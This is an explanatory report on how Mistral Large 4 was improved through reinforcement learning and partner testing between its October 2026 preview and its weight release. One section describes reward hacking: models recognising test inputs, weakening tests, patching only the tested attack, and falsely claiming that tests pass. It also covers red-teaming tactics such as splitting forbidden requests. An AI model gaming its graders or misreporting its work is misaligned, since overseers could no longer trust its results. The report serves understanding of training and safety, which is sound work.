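# How Mistral Large 4 Was Improved Between Its October 2026 Preview and Its Open-Weight Release

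## The model, the preview and the final release

Mistral Large 4 is the largest language model the French company Mistral has built. It reads text and images and writes text, including computer code. It can also act as an agent, running commands and reading the results over many steps until it finishes a task. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Nolan (2026) notes in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the company's models have generally trailed the top American systems.

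On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 through its API, which lets other people's software send requests to a model on Mistral's servers. On 29 October it published the final release, which anyone can download. In the 23 days between, Mistral continued training the model while selected partners tested it. It then reported much better results in coding and some improvement in cybersecurity.

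The model's nickname, Le Chonk, comes from a joke. In June 2026, people on X and Reddit invented a gigantic Mistral model called "Le Chaton Fat" and posted fake benchmark charts for it (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). "Chonk" is internet slang for a very fat cat.

### Size and design

A language model consists of a list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. Training changes only the parameters. Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, according to Mistral's documentation. Its predecessor, Mistral Large 3, had 675 billion.

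Large 4 has a mixture-of-experts design, so it uses only a small part of that total on any given piece of text. Layers of the network contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token, the unit of text (often part of a word) that a model reads and writes. According to Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, the router picks 4 of 128 experts (about 3%), and one shared expert also processes every token. Together with the shared expert and the parts of the network that every token passes through, the chosen experts bring the number of active parameters to 49 billion per token, a little under 5% of the total.

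This design is attractive because it gives the model the storage capacity of a trillion parameters while keeping the computation for each token closer to that of a model one-twentieth the size. All the experts still have to be loaded in memory, because the router may select any of them for the next token.

Reports about Large 4 also give a second figure for its active parameters, 52 billion, which describes the same model. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, explains the difference from the model card, the page of specifications that Mistral published with the weights. The 52 billion figure includes the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers at the start, and the output layer, which turns numbers back into a choice of token at the end. Press reports on 6 October used 49 billion and some on 29 October used 52 billion, so readers could wrongly conclude that the model had grown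 by three billion parameters in three weeks.

A separate vision encoder with 1.6 billion parameters converts images into a form the language model can process. The model can take in up to a million tokens at once. It does not produce images or sound.

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch, without starting from another model's parameters. It used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres. Press reports round this to 4,000 and say that training took about two months and drew roughly 10 megawatts. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that this was "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

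### Pretraining, post-training and checkpoints

Companies build a model like this in two stages, and the distinction matters for everything that happened in October.

The first stage is pretraining. The model processes an enormous body of text, which for Large 4 covered more than 160 languages, and predicts the next token at each point. Training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. Pretraining teaches a model language, programming and facts, but the resulting model is only very good at continuing text. It does not reliably follow instructions, and it has had no practice at completing tasks.

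Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it aims to make the model useful, capable at tasks and safe. The most important method for this report is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a faulty program, and a grader scores the attempt. The training software then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Throughout both stages, engineers save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the parameters at one moment. Each checkpoint is a working model that its owner can run, test, sell access to or resume training from, so a company can show a model to the public and keep improving it for weeks. Mistral put one checkpoint behind its API on 6 October and kept training, without having to repeat the expensive pretraining. A company that serves a model from its own machines can also swap in a better checkpoint without asking its customers to install anything.

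Reinforcement learning has no natural end point, so developers must judge when to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* that this phase was still under way on the day of the preview and that Mistral said the gains had not begun to slow. On 29 October Mistral again reported "no signs of saturation". Maier objects that this is a forecast and not a result, which is fair, because past gains do not guarantee future ones. But if Mistral is right, the final release is also an interim checkpoint, the best one the company had by the publication date.

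### What open weights are

A model's weights are its parameters. A company that releases open weights lets anyone download them, run the model on their own hardware and train it further, though the licence may restrict some uses. Most leading models are closed, and customers can use them only through the maker's API.

For some customers, the main difference is control. A customer who runs the weights decides where the data goes, and the maker cannot withdraw the model. By contrast, Nolan notes that in June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks. Stock told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries ask above all for "business continuity".

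Large 4 is too big to fit on a desktop computer. Its 1.05 trillion parameters fill about a terabyte of memory when stored at one byte each. The standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs. Mistral also published a compressed version, which stores the parameters less precisely and runs on four B200 or B300 GPUs, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

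The model's licence, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, is a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. It lets anyone use, change, retrain and share the weights, commercially or not. However, a company that sells hosted access to models needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use.

Publishing weights is also hard to undo. Mistral can correct a fault in the model behind its API within a day, but it cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. Cornelißen raises this problem when discussing misuse. Mistral has announced that it will tighten the model's safeguards over the coming months, but people who run their own copy will benefit only if they download a newer version. This is a good reason for a company to test a model in public before releasing its weights.

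### From 6 to 29 October

When Mistral opened the preview on 6 October, it promised the weights by the end of the month. Franzen and Stanciuc both gave 27 October as the planned release date.

Between the preview and the release, Mistral planned to have cybersecurity firms, vetted partners and state authorities test the model in realistic settings, with fewer restrictions than the public had. Meanwhile, it would continue reinforcement learning and, as Franzen reports, tune the final checkpoint. Lample, the company's chief scientist, expected the model to improve as this training continued. Mistral therefore described its first benchmark results as preliminary and likely to change before it released the weights.

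Mistral published the weights on Thursday 29 October on Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. This was two days after the date reported in the press but within Mistral's own deadline. The model was also available from the start through several hosting services, including OpenRouter and Microsoft Foundry, so people could try it without their own GPUs.

### What changed and what stayed the same

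| | Preview (6 October) | Final release (29 October) |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.05 trillion | 1.05 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 49 billion | 49 billion (52 billion with embedding and output layers) |
| Longest input | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Input and output | Text and images in, text out | Text and images in, text out |
| Reinforcement learning | Still running | About three more weeks |
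| Reasoning modes | None, high | Low, medium, high |
| Access | API | API and downloadable weights |

The upper half of the table is evidence that Mistral did not change the underlying model. Its documentation for the preview and its model card for the final release describe the same design at the same size. Mistral also reports no new round of pretraining and no new component, and Stock attributed the gains to three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

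This is good evidence, though it all comes from Mistral. Outsiders cannot compare the two sets of parameters, because the company offered the preview only through its API. A detailed technical report was still to come when Cornelißen wrote on 30 October.

Three things did change. The first is the training itself, which altered the values of the parameters without altering their number or arrangement.

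Large 4 can write out intermediate reasoning before it answers and between the steps of a longer task, and its reasoning mode controls how much it writes. The preview offered two modes, "high" and "none". According to Stanciuc, early testers wanted finer control, so Mistral added a medium mode for everyday tasks and replaced "none" with a low mode. High remains the default.

Mistral also reports improving the model's guardrails, its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. In the company's tests, the final release refused slightly more malicious cybersecurity requests than the preview, while still helping with legitimate defensive work.

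The design and the pretraining did not change between the October 2026 preview and the final release, which makes the two versions unusually easy to compare. New versions of a model often differ in size, data and training method all at once, so nobody outside the company can tell which change produced the gain. Here, if the same test under the same conditions gives a different score, the difference should come from about three weeks of post-training, apart from chance variation. The test conditions need to be checked for each score, because a different time limit or set of tools can move a result by several points.

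### Mistral's claim and the rival models

On 29 October Mistral described Large 4 as the "best open-weight model for coding" and "among the world's most capable ...". It based the coding claim mainly on three tests. It said the model leads all open-weight models on FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench and ties with the best of them on the Coding Agent Index, which comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models. Mistral also wrote in its announcement of advancing the frontier of open models in cybersecurity. Stock told Nolan more bluntly that Large 4 was now the best open-weight model "on cyber in particular and coding".

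Mistral's general claim had been more modest at the preview three weeks earlier. It called the model competitive with the strongest open models in the world and well ahead of any from the United States or Europe, though it already claimed first place among open models in a few fields, including cybersecurity. The preview and release claims both concern only open models, and Mistral did not say that Large 4 had caught up with the best closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

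The open models that Mistral Large 4 has to beat are Chinese. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash comes from DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose low-cost models drew worldwide attention in early 2025. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes GLM-5.3, which Nolan describes as previously the best open model in the world. Z.ai also makes GLM-5.3 Flash, a separate model that scores quite differently from GLM-5.3 on some tests. Moonshot makes Kimi K3, and at the end of October it was about to release a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaomi, better known for its phones, makes MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

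Mistral changed some of the rival models in its coding charts between the two announcements. On 6 October it included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, and by 29 October it had replaced them with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 was the main Chinese rival in both sets of charts, which also included Beam, an open model that the American company Reflection AI had announced a day before the preview.

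## Reinforcement learning on harder and harder tasks

Mistral has published little about how it ran the three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, but the method is public. The company described one of its earlier runs in 2025, and several other developers described theirs in 2026, with settings and results. These accounts give a good idea of what such a run involves and how much it can plausibly achieve.

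### One training step

A run repeats a three-stage cycle hundreds or thousands of times. First, the model attempts some tasks. Next, a program called the trainer uses the scored attempts to calculate new weights. Finally, the machines that generate attempts receive those weights. *Miles v0.1* (2026), RadixArk's description of its software for such runs, divides the work into these stages.

Each task comes with an environment. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. One folder holds 412 photos and a backup folder holds 389. The model must find every backup photo that is byte-for-byte identical to one in the first folder, move it to a third folder and list it in a report file. The environment for this task consists of the written instruction, a container (an isolated space on a computer where the model can run commands) and a set of tests.

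The model reads the instruction, reasons briefly and issues one command. The container runs it and returns the output, which the model reads before issuing the next command. A rollout ends when the model submits its work or reaches a step limit. The tests then check that the third folder contains all the true duplicates and nothing else, and that the report lists every file the model moved. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

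A single reward provides little information, because a success may only mean that the task was easy. So the software gives the model the same task many times, often 16, with a fresh container each time. The attempts differ because a language model picks its tokens partly at random. These attempts form a group, and the trainer compares each attempt's reward with the others in the group.

This is the idea behind Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Mistral used it for its 2025 reasoning models, and other developers were still using versions of it in 2026. GRPO gives each attempt a number called the advantage:

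advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group mean is the average reward, and the standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A success changes the model more when successes are rare. If only one of the 16 attempts succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.26.

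Developers adjust this formula. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, trained a small coding model called Mellum 2 without the division. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes subtracting only the average reward of the other 15 attempts from each attempt's reward. A lone success then has an advantage of 1, a little under twice the advantage of a success when half the group succeeds. With the division, it would be nearly four times as large. Developers choose how much extra weight to give a rare success, and Mistral's choice for Large 4 is unknown.

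The trainer then adjusts the weights to make every token the model wrote in an attempt slightly more likely in the same situation if the attempt's advantage is positive, or slightly less likely if it is negative. Most recipes also cap these changes so that one lucky batch of attempts doesn't distort the model. In the JetBrains run, the trainer stops adjusting a token's probability within an update once it has risen by 28% or fallen by 20%.

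This procedure is crude because it assigns one advantage to the whole attempt, without distinguishing the commands that helped from those that didn't. If the model succeeds despite a foolish command, the update reinforces that command too. Over many attempts, good commands should appear more often in successes than in failures, and much of the error should cancel out. Some bad habits survive, though, because they don't cause attempts to fail.

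In practice, the three stages overlap. Attempts at agent tasks vary widely in length, and if the trainer waited for the slowest one, most of the GPUs would sit idle. Miles and the JetBrains system therefore keep generating attempts while the trainer works, so some attempts come from slightly outdated weights. JetBrains allows a lag of at most two training steps.

### Why the tasks have to get harder

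If all 16 attempts at a task receive the same reward, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to the update, although it took as much compute to generate as any other.

If a model solves a task 99% of the time, the chance that it succeeds 16 times in a row is 0.99 to the 16th power, or about 85%, so about 85% of groups on this task are wasted. The same share is wasted on a task that the model solves only 1% of the time, because all 16 attempts fail. When the model solves a task half the time, all 16 results are identical in only about one in 33,000 groups.

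| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of 16 with identical rewards | Useful groups out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% | 256 |
| 80% or 20% | 3% | 249 |
| 90% or 10% | 19% | 209 |
| 95% or 5% | 44% | 143 |
| 99% or 1% | 85% | 38 |

The last column uses 256 tasks because JetBrains trained on that many in each step. If the model had solved each task 99% of the time, it would have learned from only 38 of them.

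Training pushes tasks towards the bottom of this table. A task that the model solved half the time in the first week may be one it solves almost every time by the third. If the developer keeps the same tasks, the model spends more and more of its attempts on things it can already do, and progress slows. The slowdown makes the model look as if it has reached the limit of its ability, when it has only run out of useful tasks.

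The simplest remedy is to discard the useless groups, which Miles can do before they reach the trainer. Kojic and colleagues generate about 1.5 times as many groups as they need, or about 384 for 256, and discard those whose rewards are all identical. They can therefore lose a third of the groups and still have enough. If all the tasks were equally difficult, the spare groups would run out at a success rate of about 93%. Discarding groups keeps the updates at full size but does not recover the computing time spent generating them.

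Choosing suitable tasks beforehand takes less compute. Mistral did this in 2025 for Magistral, its first family of reasoning models, which it trained on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. *Magistral Summary*, an online guide to Mistral's account of that work, describes how the company filtered the problems by difficulty in two passes, the first with Mistral Large 2, a weaker model. Mistral argued that a single pass with Large 2 would have discarded some hard but solvable problems as impossible, because the model would have failed them every time. A problem's difficulty depends on the model attempting it, so a developer has to measure it again as the model improves.

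Mistral then trained the larger version, Magistral Medium, in several stages, requiring among other things that the problems not become too easy. It learned by reinforcement learning alone, without imitating an existing reasoning model's answers, and its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose by nearly 50 percentage points. So by October 2026 Mistral had at least 16 months' experience of matching task difficulty to a model's ability.

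JetBrains controlled difficulty differently when it trained two versions of Mellum 2, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. For the reasoning version, it replaced some of the mathematics problems with a harder set. JetBrains also gives partial credit on many coding tasks, where the reward is the fraction of tests that pass. This makes harder tasks usable because, even if every attempt fails, one that passes seven tests out of ten earns more than one that passes three, and the model can learn from the difference. However, partial credit also rewards the model for programs that do not work.

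Tian and colleagues start the model in the middle of a task. An agent may take dozens of steps and go wrong at only one or two of them, so attempts from the beginning mostly repeat steps the model already gets right. The researchers found the points just before typical mistakes and began the rollouts there. They had to rebuild the container's state by rerunning all the earlier commands, which worked for only 219 of 640 starting points because many commands gave different output the second time. Building good environments is painstaking and can limit a run as much as the supply of GPUs does.

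When a task is so hard that the model never succeeds, developers usually first train it to imitate examples. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which covers the training of groups of cooperating agents, used 38,374 worked examples written by Z.ai's GLM-5.2 before reinforcement learning began. The number was deliberately small, to leave the model free to explore. By comparison, NVIDIA used about 10 million examples for its Nemotron 3 Ultra.

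### How software grades an attempt

The JetBrains run for the direct-answer model lasted 500 steps with 4,096 attempts in each, or about two million attempts. That is too many for people to grade, so software has to do it. This favours skills that a program can check, which is probably one reason companies report their largest gains from this kind of training in coding, mathematics and tool use.

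Coding tasks are usually graded by tests that the model cannot see. A typical task starts from a real program with a known fault. Some tests fail because of the fault and should pass once the model fixes it. Others already pass and must keep passing, so the model cannot fix one function by breaking another. JetBrains wrote its own collection of coding tasks in twelve languages, including writing a program from scratch, debugging from an error report, changing how a program behaves and hardening it against attack.

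Defensive security tasks can work similarly. The grader has an input that exposes a known flaw in a program. After the model writes a repair, the grader runs that input to check whether the flaw is gone, then runs the program's ordinary tests. The ordinary tests are needed because deleting the affected feature would also remove the flaw.

The Cyber Index from Artificial Analysis scores models on similar work. According to Mistral, a model must find flaws, confirm that they are real and repair them without breaking the program. Mistral has not disclosed how it grades its own security training, but tasks like these are an obvious choice.

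Some results, such as a written report, have no simple test, so developers ask another language model to grade the work against a list of criteria. *Avalon-M1* used GLM-5.2 for this. These graders work on many more tasks than simple tests do, but they make mistakes. Kojic and colleagues preferred rewards that a program can verify, because errors from a trained grader could outweigh the real signal.

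The JetBrains system gives zero to an answer it cannot score, but tries again if the grading machinery fails. Otherwise, a network failure would teach the model that correct work is wrong.

### How a model can game the grader

Reinforcement learning raises the model's score on whatever the grader measures, which is never exactly what the developer wants. If the model can see the tests, it may write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. If it can edit the tests, it may weaken them. A security repair may block only the input the grader tries and leave the underlying flaw open. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because when an attempt happens to use a shortcut and receives a high reward, the training update makes that shortcut more likely.

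Developers can block the known tricks by hiding the tests, restoring clean copies before grading and trying several variants of an attack. Bad behaviour that does not affect the result is harder to deal with. Tian and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, in 2,017 terminal environments and found 12,746 wrong steps. Eight recurring mistakes accounted for 52% of them. The most common was making false claims about tests, such as reporting that they pass without running them.

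A grader that checks only the final state cannot correct this, because an attempt that leaves the files right earns its full reward, and training reinforces the false report along with everything else. Tian and colleagues therefore added a second grader, a language model that checks the steps just after each starting point. An attempt earned a reward only if it passed the tests and avoided the mistake. After training, the model made these mistakes 43% to 57% less often from starting points it had not seen before, depending on which of two judges counted them. This result comes from a very small model.

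The JetBrains team had a milder version of the problem. When it rewarded its direct-answer model for correct answers, the model began to reason aloud at length, often using phrases such as "wait" and "let me think". This made it more accurate, but the model was meant to be brief. The team then reduced the reward for correct answers that contained such phrases. Near the end of training, the average mathematics answer contained 0.6 of them, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The rate per thousand characters also fell, from 0.75 to 0.21, so shorter answers alone do not explain the drop.

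Reinforcement learning can also make a model less safe. On HarmBench, a test that uses harmful requests, the share of harmful responses from JetBrains' direct-answer model rose from 8.4% before reinforcement learning to 23.1% after it. The training tasks covered code, mathematics, tool use, instruction following, reasoning and general knowledge, none of which rewarded refusals. Constant practice at completing requests probably made the model more willing to complete harmful ones.

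This makes the slight rise in Large 4's refusals of malicious cybersecurity requests more interesting. If three weeks of practice on coding and security tasks pushed Large 4 towards compliance, Mistral must have offset this in some other way, perhaps by including refusals in the training, but it has not explained how.

### What comparable runs achieved

| Training run | Model | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
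| Kojic and colleagues | Mellum 2, 12 billion parameters | 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks per step, 500 steps | Programming problems (LiveCodeBench): 30.9% to 37.2%. Tool use over several turns (BFCL v3): 43.1% to 66.3% |
| Tian and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B, 4 billion parameters | 16 attempts from each starting point, 160 steps | Terminal-Bench Lite: 51.8%, against 47.4% for a rival recipe |

The JetBrains gains are very uneven because reinforcement learning mostly improves what the model practises. Scores rose by 23 points on tool use and 6 points on programming problems, but only from 77.4% to 78.1% on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge. The model got worse at noticing when a question rests on a false premise, dropping from 24% to 18%.

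Compared with these results, Mistral's reported 13-point gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a command-line terminal, is large but believable. JetBrains measured its gains from before any reinforcement learning, when easy improvements were still available, whereas Large 4 had already had a good deal of it by 6 October. A gain this large so late in training suggests that Mistral still had plenty of useful tasks or had only recently begun to train seriously on this kind of work.

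Tian and colleagues offer evidence that the choice of tasks can matter more than their number. They compared their method with TMax, a recipe that uses about 14,600 environments. With only 189 environments and 35% as many rollouts, their model scored 4.4 points higher than the published TMax model on Terminal-Bench Lite. They had used the same test to pick their best checkpoint, which inflates the score, but the TMax team did the same. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the two models were practically level, at 21.3% and 20.6%, which is still impressive given the difference in rollouts.

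The same experiment shows why scores from different test setups should be compared with caution, since test conditions alone changed one model's score by nearly five points. The TMax model's published score on Terminal-Bench Lite was 42.6%, but Tian and colleagues got 47.4% when they tested the identical weights on their own hardware.

*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a 74-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA compressed to run on a personal computer. The company trained it on simulated tasks that require many calls to outside tools, with 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks per step. The model's score on MCP-Atlas, a test of such tool use, rose from about 48 to 56, but the official score stopped rising when NVIDIA continued training.

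Each MCP-Atlas task contains several points that the model has to get right, and the model passes if it covers at least 75% of them. Average coverage kept rising during the extra training, but gains don't raise the pass rate if a task stays below the threshold, as when coverage goes from 40% to 60%, or was already above it, as when coverage goes from 80% to 95%. NVIDIA leaves open whether a longer run would eventually have raised the score. A company in this position could honestly report either continued progress or a plateau, depending on whether it chose average coverage or the pass rate.

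NVIDIA also discloses that, before reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned the model on synthetic examples targeting specific benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1. This is legitimate as long as the test questions stay out of the training data, but it can raise benchmark scores more than it raises general ability. It is unknown whether Mistral did anything similar, and a 13-point gain on one terminal test is little evidence either way.

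### What Mistral has disclosed

Mistral has disclosed little about the October training beyond its length. It wrote that it had continued "to scale reinforcement learning" and had used feedback from preview users.

Mistral says it trained Large 4 in the same training and reinforcement learning environment that customers can use through Mistral Forge, its service for training and customising models. "Environment" here means the whole training system, not the setting of a single task. Mistral also reports working with companies in finance, manufacturing, shipping, pharmaceuticals and other industries to train the model, but does not specify whether they supplied tasks, data, graders or only advice.

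The Forge connection is good advertising, since customers learn that the system they are buying can handle a trillion-parameter model, but it doesn't reveal how the model was trained. Mistral has not published the algorithm, the number of tasks, the mix of coding and security work, how it grades attempts, the number of training steps or the computing power used. On 6 October it promised to share its post-training methodology as it worked towards releasing the weights, but it does not appear to have done so by early December.

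Even the claim that the tasks became harder is an inference, since "scaling" reinforcement learning could mean more steps, more tasks, harder tasks or more GPUs. It is a strong inference, because a model learns less from a fixed set of tasks as it masters them, and Mistral took care to avoid this with Magistral. But the company may have found enough new tasks of similar difficulty, particularly if it was moving into kinds of work the model had hardly practised.

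The computing power is even harder to estimate. Mistral served the public preview from the same cluster that trained Large 4, so some of its 3,800 GPUs were answering users. *Miles v0.1* describes a run that gives a rough sense of scale. RadixArk used its software to train GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters and 40 billion active, on terminal coding tasks. A typical step took 263 seconds on 64 GPUs, about a sixtieth of Mistral's cluster. At that pace, three weeks would allow about 6,900 steps. The number for Large 4 could be very different, since a step may contain few attempts or many. Still, the JetBrains runs lasted 500 and 100 steps, so three weeks on a large cluster can allow a substantial amount of training.

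Reinforcement learning may not account for all of the gains. Franzen reports that Mistral also planned to tune the final checkpoint, and developers often make other changes at this stage. NVIDIA, for example, finished its model by merging several checkpoints into one. Mistral's explanation that the gains came from reinforcement learning is the most likely one, but only the company can check it.

The October announcement also made a stronger claim than the "no signs of saturation" that Maier called a forecast. Mistral wrote that "gains continue to accelerate." Two measurements can show that a score rose, but it takes at least three over time to show that the rise sped up. Mistral has published two for the October training, one for the preview and one for the final release.

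Mistral presumably has the missing measurements, since developers test their checkpoints constantly during a run. The claim may well be true. Large 4 still fails 59% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so it has plenty of room to improve on that test. But NVIDIA's experience is a reason to ask which measure was still rising, because progress on the training tasks, average partial credit and the share of tasks fully solved can behave differently in the same run. Kojic and colleagues published a curve for their 500-step run, testing the model every 50 steps on tasks held back from training. A similar curve for Large 4 would largely settle the question.

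## Three weeks of testing with selected partners

While Mistral continued training Large 4, two groups were using the preview under different rules. The public could use it through the API, at half price for the first two weeks, according to Mistral's developer notes. The other group, made up of security firms, vetted partners and state authorities, had what Mistral called "the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities".

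Press accounts sometimes don't make this distinction. Nolan describes the preview as limited to select partners, but only the version with reduced moderation was.

### What reduced moderation means

A hosted model can have two layers of protection against misuse. The model can be trained to refuse some requests, and this tendency is part of its weights. The company can also run a separate filter on its servers that checks requests and answers and blocks some of them.

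Mistral has built a classifier for this kind of filtering. It receives a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", along with the text to check. The software then compares the raw scores that the classifier gives to the two possible answers:

score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

The result is between 0 and 1. If "yes" has a raw score of 2 and "no" has 0, the result is about 0.88. The operator sets the threshold above which the filter blocks the text, and can change the policy by rewriting the question.

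It is unclear whether Large 4's API uses this classifier, but a filter like it would let Mistral relax the rules for one customer without retraining the model. The phrase "the same model" suggests that partners used the same weights behind a looser filter. "Expanded cyber capabilities" may mean only that partners could do work the public filter blocked, or it may mean that Mistral also added security tools or special instructions.

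### Who took part

Mistral has named few of the testers. Stanciuc reports that the company described them only as governments and enterprises. Mistral does not appear to have identified any of the state authorities, or disclosed how many partners there were or how it vetted them.

Mistral's release page carries endorsements from what the company calls "global leaders in cybersecurity". One comes from Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm that works mainly for the US government.

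Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms group Orange, has more than 3,300 specialists in 13 countries. On 29 October, the day Mistral published the weights, it announced that it would get early access to a variant of Large 4 optimised for cybersecurity, according to Boursorama's *Orange Cyberdefense annonce un partenariat avec Mistral sur la cybersécurité* (2026). It was not one of the partners that tested the model earlier in October.

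In its press release, Orange Cyberdefense describes this work as still to come. Its staff will first use the model for penetration testing (attacking a client's systems with permission to find ways in) and for reconstructing attacks after they happen. Human experts will remain responsible for all critical actions. Field feedback will help improve the model, but the partners have given no date for the resulting services, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI ouvre à Orange Cyberdefense l'accès anticipé à une version spécialisée* (2026). So there is no sign that Orange influenced the final release, and it is unclear whether its variant is related to the reduced-moderation version.

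### What the partners did

On 6 October Mistral said that its partners were "red-teaming" the model. The term comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. In computer security, a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. Testers of a language model try to get harmful help from it, for example by splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts, and assess how much damage that help could do.

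By 29 October, Mistral's emphasis had changed to the model's usefulness. It wrote that it had worked with leading security vendors in real-world environments to test the model's "strengths in vulnerability reproduction and patching". The partners may well have also tested how much the model could help an attacker, but Mistral does not appear to have published what they learned about this.

Reproducing a vulnerability means proving that a suspected flaw is real. Suppose someone reports that a program crashes when it opens an image file with a false size in its header. An engineer builds the program, creates such a file and checks whether the crash occurs. Without this step, the team may waste time on a false alarm and has no good way to test a fix.

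The malicious image file is also a first step towards an attack. A filter that checks only the request cannot easily distinguish someone who maintains the program from someone who wants to break into computers that run it. A realistic trial of defensive work therefore needed looser moderation.

Stanciuc reports that some customers have gone beyond single flaws and use Large 4 for automated penetration testing, in which specialised agents probe the customer's own applications for ways in and write up what they find.

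### Booz Allen's test

Booz Allen tested Large 4 on its internal benchmark for analysing the security of source code and reported that the model matched the recall of "other frontier cyber models" with "a compelling cost curve". It also praised Mistral's support for customising the model and keeping data in a particular country.

Recall is the share of real flaws that a model finds, so a model that finds 80 of the 100 flaws in a benchmark has a recall of 80%. But it could reach 80% by raising 100 warnings, 20 of them false, or by raising 1,000 warnings, 920 of them false. Booz Allen's statement could describe either model, though the second would be nearly useless to a team that has to check each warning by hand.

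Cost also complicates the comparison, because a user can run a cheap model several times and pool the results. If each run found a random half of the flaws, two runs would find three quarters of them. Real runs tend to miss the same flaws, so the gain would be smaller, but the number of runs still matters. Booz Allen's endorsement contains no recall figures, prices or names of rival models, and readers can't tell from it whether the firm tested the preview or a later checkpoint.

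The firm has published more about other tests than about its test of Large 4, for which there is only the testimonial. In June, Booz Allen (2026) released *What's In America's Code?*, a study of four Chinese models and one American model with more than 2,800 trials and nearly 450,000 lines of code. The report names all five models and explains that some tasks asked them to find 10 planted security flaws. Planting the flaws makes recall easy to measure because the tester knows how many there are.

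Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in Mistral. TBPN Digest's *Booz Allen Hamilton CEO on AI in government* (2026) describes the firm's partnership with the investment company Andreessen Horowitz, which aims to bring technology from Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio into government work. The partnership's first work was with Mistral, on defence problems for NATO. Franzen names Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, as an investor in Mistral.

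An endorsement without figures from a business partner is weak evidence, though the result may still be correct. A contractor that wants to use a model for military clients has good reason to check that it works, and a model is less likely to have seen the answers to an internal benchmark in training. The independent tests by Artificial Analysis are much better evidence of the model's skill, and LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) concludes that they confirm Mistral's claims about security.

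### How feedback reached the model

The low and medium reasoning modes are the only change that public information clearly links to a request from the testers. Even this change may have involved training, since a model has to learn to work well with less reasoning.

It is less clear whether feedback shaped the rest of the training. Mistral says it used feedback while it continued training, but this would be true even if the two efforts were separate. *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* (Dotson, 2026) likewise lists customer testing alongside the extra training. Stanciuc goes further and describes the training as guided by customer feedback.

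Turning a complaint into training tasks takes time. If a partner noticed that the model repaired flaws by switching off the affected feature, Mistral's engineers would need to build new environments around similar flaws, possibly without the partner's code, which is often confidential. A complaint from the first week could plausibly have led to new tasks by the third, but one from the last week probably came too late.

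Mistral had quicker options, such as giving more weight to existing tasks like those testers found difficult, correcting a grader that rewarded the wrong thing, or using the complaints to choose between finished checkpoints. Most likely, feedback influenced the settings and perhaps the mix of tasks, while most of the gain came from reinforcement learning that Mistral had planned anyway.

### Misuse during the preview

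According to Maier, Mistral reported when it released the weights that it had seen some cyber misuse in the public preview's live traffic, meaning requests from real users rather than prompts written by testers. Mistral said it was adjusting its guardrails.

Maier does not say how many cases there were, what the users wanted, or whether the model helped them. Mistral's usage policy, quoted by ConductAtlas, prohibits using its products to compromise anyone's security, including by "creating malware and exploiting vulnerabilities". Counting violations would require some judgement, because a request to probe a login page looks much the same whether or not the user owns the site.

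The selected partners were unlikely to reveal this problem because Mistral had vetted them and trusted them. They could test the model's capabilities, but Mistral could learn what strangers would try to do with it only by running a public service.

Mistral was still adjusting the guardrails when it published the weights, so people who downloaded the model on 29 October got unfinished versions of them. The added danger may have been small, because two Chinese open-weight models scored higher than Large 4 on the Cyber Index, which measures defensive skills that attackers could also use.

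### Why test before publishing the weights

Stock told Nolan that once a model's weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access". He meant this as a benefit to customers, but it also means that nobody can cut off criminals who use the model.

| | Public preview | Partner version | Downloaded final release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone, through the API | Security firms, vetted partners, state authorities | Anyone |
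| Limits on security work | Trained refusals and Mistral's moderation | Reduced moderation | Trained refusals, which a user can remove |
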